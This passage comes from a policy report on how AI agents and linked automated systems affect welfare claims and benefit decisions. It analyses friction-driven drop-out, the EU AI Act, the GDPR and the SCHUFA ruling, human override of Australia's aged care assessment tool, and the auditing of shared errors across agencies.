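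How much a fee deters people depends on what is at stake and what they can afford. Someone with a one in five chance of winning would lose money on average by paying €15 to dispute anything worth less than €75, which buys a lot of food for a family on basic income support.

### Who drops out

Friction that takes effort instead of money works differently, because an agent can do the work for the claimant. Suppose an office can decide 10,000 claims a month and receives that many, 2,000 of them from people with AI agents. More people then get agents, which adds 3,000 claims. The office asks for more documents and forms until claims fall back to 10,000.

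| | Claims without agents | Claims with agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| After agents spread | 8,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| After friction that deters only people without agents | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| After friction that deters everyone equally | 6,154 | 3,846 | 10,000 |

If the agents handle all the new paperwork, the 3,000 claims that disappear must come from the 8,000 people without agents, 37.5% of whom drop out. The office's monthly total returns to its starting level, so its managers could easily believe they had solved the problem without hurting anyone.

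The loop can then repeat. Suppose half of the 3,000 people who dropped out get agents and claim again. The office now receives 11,500 claims and adds enough friction to remove another 1,500. These come from the 5,000 who still claim without help, so 30% of them drop out, leaving 3,500 of the original 8,000.

These numbers are invented and describe the extreme case, in which agents evade friction completely. An in-person interview, for example, would deter people in both groups because an agent can't attend it. None of the evidence from the 14 friction cases shows who stopped applying. The nearest measurement is from Indiana, where renewals under the automated system drove out needier recipients.

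AI tools on the agency's side could also affect whose claims succeed. Duisburg's court reports that some people use chatbots to overcome a language barrier. An agency that treated polished prose as a sign of fraud would suspect these people first, much as the welfare scenario predicts, although no agency in these cases reportedly does this. Baden-Württemberg is developing an assistant that organises and summarises long filings for judges, who will still decide every case themselves. Selected social courts will test it from 2027. Judges there could read a random sample of filings in full to see how often the summary omits the only valid point in a long filing.

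### More claims as a gain

A surge in claims could also mean that more people are getting what the law promises them. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, and no AI was involved. Fuchsloch calls the lower barrier to the courts an opportunity and a success as well as a problem.

Officials tend to dismiss this by pointing out how rarely the new applications succeed. Hesse's justice minister called the success rate of AI-written urgent applications extremely low. But more people can win even as the success rate falls. For example, if a quarter of Lower Saxony's 1,495 urgent applications had succeeded in the first half of 2025, and only 15% of the 3,083 a year later, the number of people who won would still have risen from about 374 to about 462. Actual figures are available for ordinary lawsuits in Saxony, where claimants won at least partly in 21%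 of the cases that courts decided in 2025, down from 23% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. That fall is too small to suggest that worthless cases now dominate, though most lawsuits from late 2025 won't have been decided yet.

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to contain most surges, as they contained earlier ones. The strain they found is modest compared with past campaigns of mass comments on proposed rules, and officials in Germany and Japan have already dismissed AI-written consultation responses in batches. This precedent is weaker for benefits, because a ministry doesn't have to answer each person who comments on an energy plan, whereas a court can't dismiss a thousand people's rent disputes together. Schmitz and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the governments' responses to surges worked. Friction contains a surge by making people give up, so some people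 may have lost out even when a surge ends.

They recommend that governments prepare before a surge arrives, mainly by connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems. An office that knows who is applying can limit requests per person and fill in the details it already holds, which saves effort for people with or without agents. Each German social court already has a free desk where staff listen to a claimant's problem and write it down in a usable form, and Fuchsloch thinks the courts should do more to tell people about it.

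## What the law requires of linked systems

A law can address an emergent harm by making somebody responsible for the combined effect, or by regulating a link the effect depends on, such as the passing of a risk flag from one system to another. The European Union's rules on AI in welfare are unusually detailed, and almost all of them take the second approach.

### Whether the ban on social scoring covers a score nobody designed

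The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it treats as high-risk. Article 5 bans social scoring, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, when the resulting score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

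Much of this fits the cleaner in the welfare scenario. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count a label as a score and list address, income and household members among personal characteristics. Singling someone out for extra inspections is unfavourable treatment even if it does no further damage. An agency can breach the ban by using another organisation's score, even if the score is not the only reason for the treatment, provided it plays a sufficiently important role. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to build a social score.

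The condition about context or proportion is harder to meet. In one of the Commission's examples, a welfare agency breaks the law by estimating fraud from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social platforms. Under the same example, the agency may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to allocating the benefit. The number of people in the cleaner's flat is relevant to a rent allowance, so the housing office could argue that the contexts are related. But refusing her because of a flag, when she has done nothing wrong, looks unjustified, whereas asking her for two more payslips probably doesn't.

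The ban also applies only where there is an identifiable score. If the housing office's AI agent rates the cleaner using three agencies' flags, the agent is classifying her, and the ban could apply even though nobody designed a shared rating. If the three agencies separately misjudge her because they all read the same faulty tax record, each has its own score with a defensible purpose. The shared rating then appears only when somebody compares the files, and the ban probably doesn't cover it.

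A second ban in Article 5 might, at a stretch, protect people who stop claiming. It covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias against poor people as exploitation, but it does if the agency knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct it. An agency that knew its unlawful flags were driving poor families off a benefit might fit this description. However, most of the Commission's examples are scams, predatory advertising and addictive products, and an agency is unlikely to know why people stopped claiming unless it has looked.

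### High-risk duties, postponed to December 2027

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act include public authorities' use of AI to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency might argue that a model that only selects claims for checking does none of these things. If the model falls under Annex III, the agency can't rely on the Act's exemption for minor preparatory tasks, because that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

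The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. A system in use before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although the original Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply.

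The Act also covers only AI. Its introductory text excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover Robodebt's division by 26 or a register such as FSV.

To limit feedback loops, Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. This describes the loop between North and South. But a model that staff retrain once a year, as Rotterdam's staff did, might count as a series of fixed versions rather than a system that continues to learn.

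The duty also falls on each developer separately. If two agencies' models are stable alone but unstable together, as in the earlier example, each developer could meet the duty without noticing the problem.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering emergent harm. Developers must monitor their high-risk systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. To do this they would need data from other agencies, but the article does not oblige those agencies to supply it. Caseworkers, registers and debts are not AI systems, so a developer could leave them out of the analysis, even though errors passed through them in the Dutch and Australian cases. The European Parliament and Council dropped the plan for a mandatory monitoring template and told the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Including a question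 in the template about which other bodies receive a system's outputs would add little work.

Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under Article 27, they describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Three agencies with their own models would write separate assessments, and each could be accurate without mentioning that all three models use the same tax record. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets an organisation write one data protection assessment for several similar operations, but neither law requires agencies to assess the combined effect of their systems.

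The 2026 amendment adds Article 4a, which lets agencies that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It does not require them to look. An agency must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and may not let other parties see them. Two agencies could therefore each test their own model for ethnic bias and compare totals, but they couldn't use this permission to pool their files and find out whether they were failing the same minority families.

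### A risk flag under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an official make the final decision after the system produces a score.

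In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

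The same reasoning can be applied to the cleaner. Suppose income support's model flags her, but an official there examines her papers and pays her anyway, so no automated decision has harmed her yet. The housing office then receives the flag, and its officials refuse nearly everyone who has one. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the flag would probably count as an automated decision, so income support would have to answer for the housing office's refusal. It would need a legal basis with safeguards, and the cleaner could contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. SCHUFA concerned a loan contract, but European data protection authorities list the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect.

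The court did not set a percentage for "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the housing office refuses 30 of every 100 flagged applicants and 10 of every 100 others, the flag has tripled the risk of refusal. But 70 of every 100 flagged applicants still get the allowance, so the office could say that its officials make up their own minds.

An AI agent that counts copied flags as separate evidence might pay someone with one flag and refuse someone with three. No single flag would then decide the outcome, so it would be hard to say which agency's score the housing office drew on strongly. Article 22 would still apply to the housing office's own decision if no official took a real part in it. But the office would then have to explain flags built on data it had never seen, much the same problem the court tried to solve in SCHUFA. The ruling does not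 cover the childcare office, which misjudges the cleaner with its own model and never receives a flag.

Article 19 of the GDPR may help her more. An organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If income support deleted the cleaner's flag, it would have to notify the housing office. In the scenario, the flag outlasts the decision to clear her, and this notification would prevent that. But a flag meaning "14% likely to be wrong" is not false just because her claim turned out to be correct, so income support might deny that there is anything to correct. Article 19 also doesn't oblige the housing office to reopen a refusal.

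A claimant also has to know that the flag exists. An agency that receives her data from another agency must normally tell her, unless a law expressly provides for the sharing and protects her interests. SyRI's secrecy was one reason the Dutch court ruled against it. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, the court relied on the human right to private life and used the GDPR's principles to interpret it, so shared flags that fall outside Article 22 may still be unlawful.

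### When a human reviewer can catch a mistake

These laws rely heavily on officials who can disagree with the software. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output and must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Studies of how well officials do this have had mixed results.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a technical fault that caused the screening tool in Allegheny County's child welfare office to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, including what the caller had said.

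*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had just made them alert to it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable.

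The Allegheny result suggests that reviewers do best when they have information the software lacks. An official at the housing office who sees only three flags has no such information and can't tell that the flags are copies. Article 14 requires that she be able to refuse the system's advice, but this helps little if she has no reason to do so.

### Australia's aged care tool

Australia removed the power to override an algorithm from people who had independent knowledge of the case. In November 2025 it introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to decide how much funded care older people get at home. A trained assessor records a person's health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm then assigns the funding level, which the assessor cannot change even if she thinks it is wrong (HelloCare, 2026). Liao writes in Aged Care Guide that early guidance had promised an override, but the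 department removed it before launch. A Senate inquiry heard that this decision was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

An internal note in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that delegates, officials with legal authority to decide, formally set each person's level under section 78 of the aged care law. But they must follow the methods that the rules prescribe. This arrangement would probably fail the SCHUFA test, which depends on how strongly the human relies on the score, though it would pass a test that required only that a human sign the decision.

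The minister, Sam Rae, defended the tool in parliament in February, saying that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He describes the inputs fairly, but his answer doesn't help someone whose problem has no field on the form.

There is little evidence about the error rate. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but these were not a random sample. The Nationals, an opposition party, claim in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that review requests rose nearly six-fold in a year and that officials admitted to having run no live trial. The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced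 an investigation in April 2026. The government announced a three-month review in June, but it excluded human oversight, according to Egan (2026), *Human oversight not part of IAT review*.

The opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock then sponsored a bill to restore the override. It would let assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. As described, it would not let them lower awards that were too generous, which fits a concern with wrongful refusals but would also raise costs. The Senate passed the bill against Labor's opposition, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). The bill must also pass the lower house, where Labor has a majority. Rae promised his own mechanism instead, while the opposition argued that only legislation could guarantee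 human review.

The IAT is a single system, and an override would probably fix most of its problems. In a linked system, the same override would change one agency's decision and leave the others unchanged.

### The UK's rules and Australia's plans

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D, which let organisations make significant decisions without human involvement if they inform the person affected, allow them to respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as decisions on most disability claims will. These rules cover only decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but are not bound by it. The Social Security Act 1998 had already allowed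 computers to make benefit decisions.

Caseworkers at the Department for Work and Pensions review each request flagged by its advances model, so the department can argue that a human decides. The law does not require it to check whether the same person is repeatedly assessed by several of its models.

Australia's Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a 2024 change to privacy law will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially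 assist. An audit body with access to several departments could look for shared errors, which can't be found by reading each department's privacy policy.

### Who answers for the combined effect, and who holds the records

Under the EU rules, each agency and each developer is responsible for its own system. National supervisors can examine several systems, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through those supervisors. But these documents describe how each system works and don't identify people whom several systems have refused. Supervision can also be split, because the European Parliament and Council gave the EU's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but left other organisations that use those systems to national supervisors. If three welfare agencies bought the same assistant of this kind, the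 AI Office would oversee its developer and a national supervisor would oversee the agencies.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including those caused by their algorithms. No welfare ministry has a matching duty to assess the combined effects of its agencies' systems.

The records that would show a combined effect also lie in different places:

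| What an investigator would need to know | Who holds the record | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Which agencies received the cleaner's flag | The agency that raised it | She can't ask about a flag she has never heard of |
| How each model scored her | Each agency, in its system's logs | The AI Act requires agencies to keep logs for at least six months, while the Dutch childcare errors took years to correct |
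| Whether every agency refused her | Each agency, for its own decision | Nobody has to match the decisions |
| Whether she stopped claiming although she was entitled | Usually nobody | An agency has no file on someone who doesn't apply |

Matching the agencies' decisions raises a legal problem, because the SyRI court objected to bulk linking of personal files. An auditor would need far less data than SyRI collected. The auditor could take a random sample of 10,000 people who applied to all three agencies, replace their names with codes, and never report individuals back to caseworkers. Experts would re-examine only the files of people whom all three agencies had refused. A single audit could show whether the agencies' errors were independent or came from the shared tax-record fault. At the error rates used earlier, the auditor would expect to find about 10 people wrongly refused by all three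 agencies if the errors were independent, and about 107 if the agencies shared the fault.
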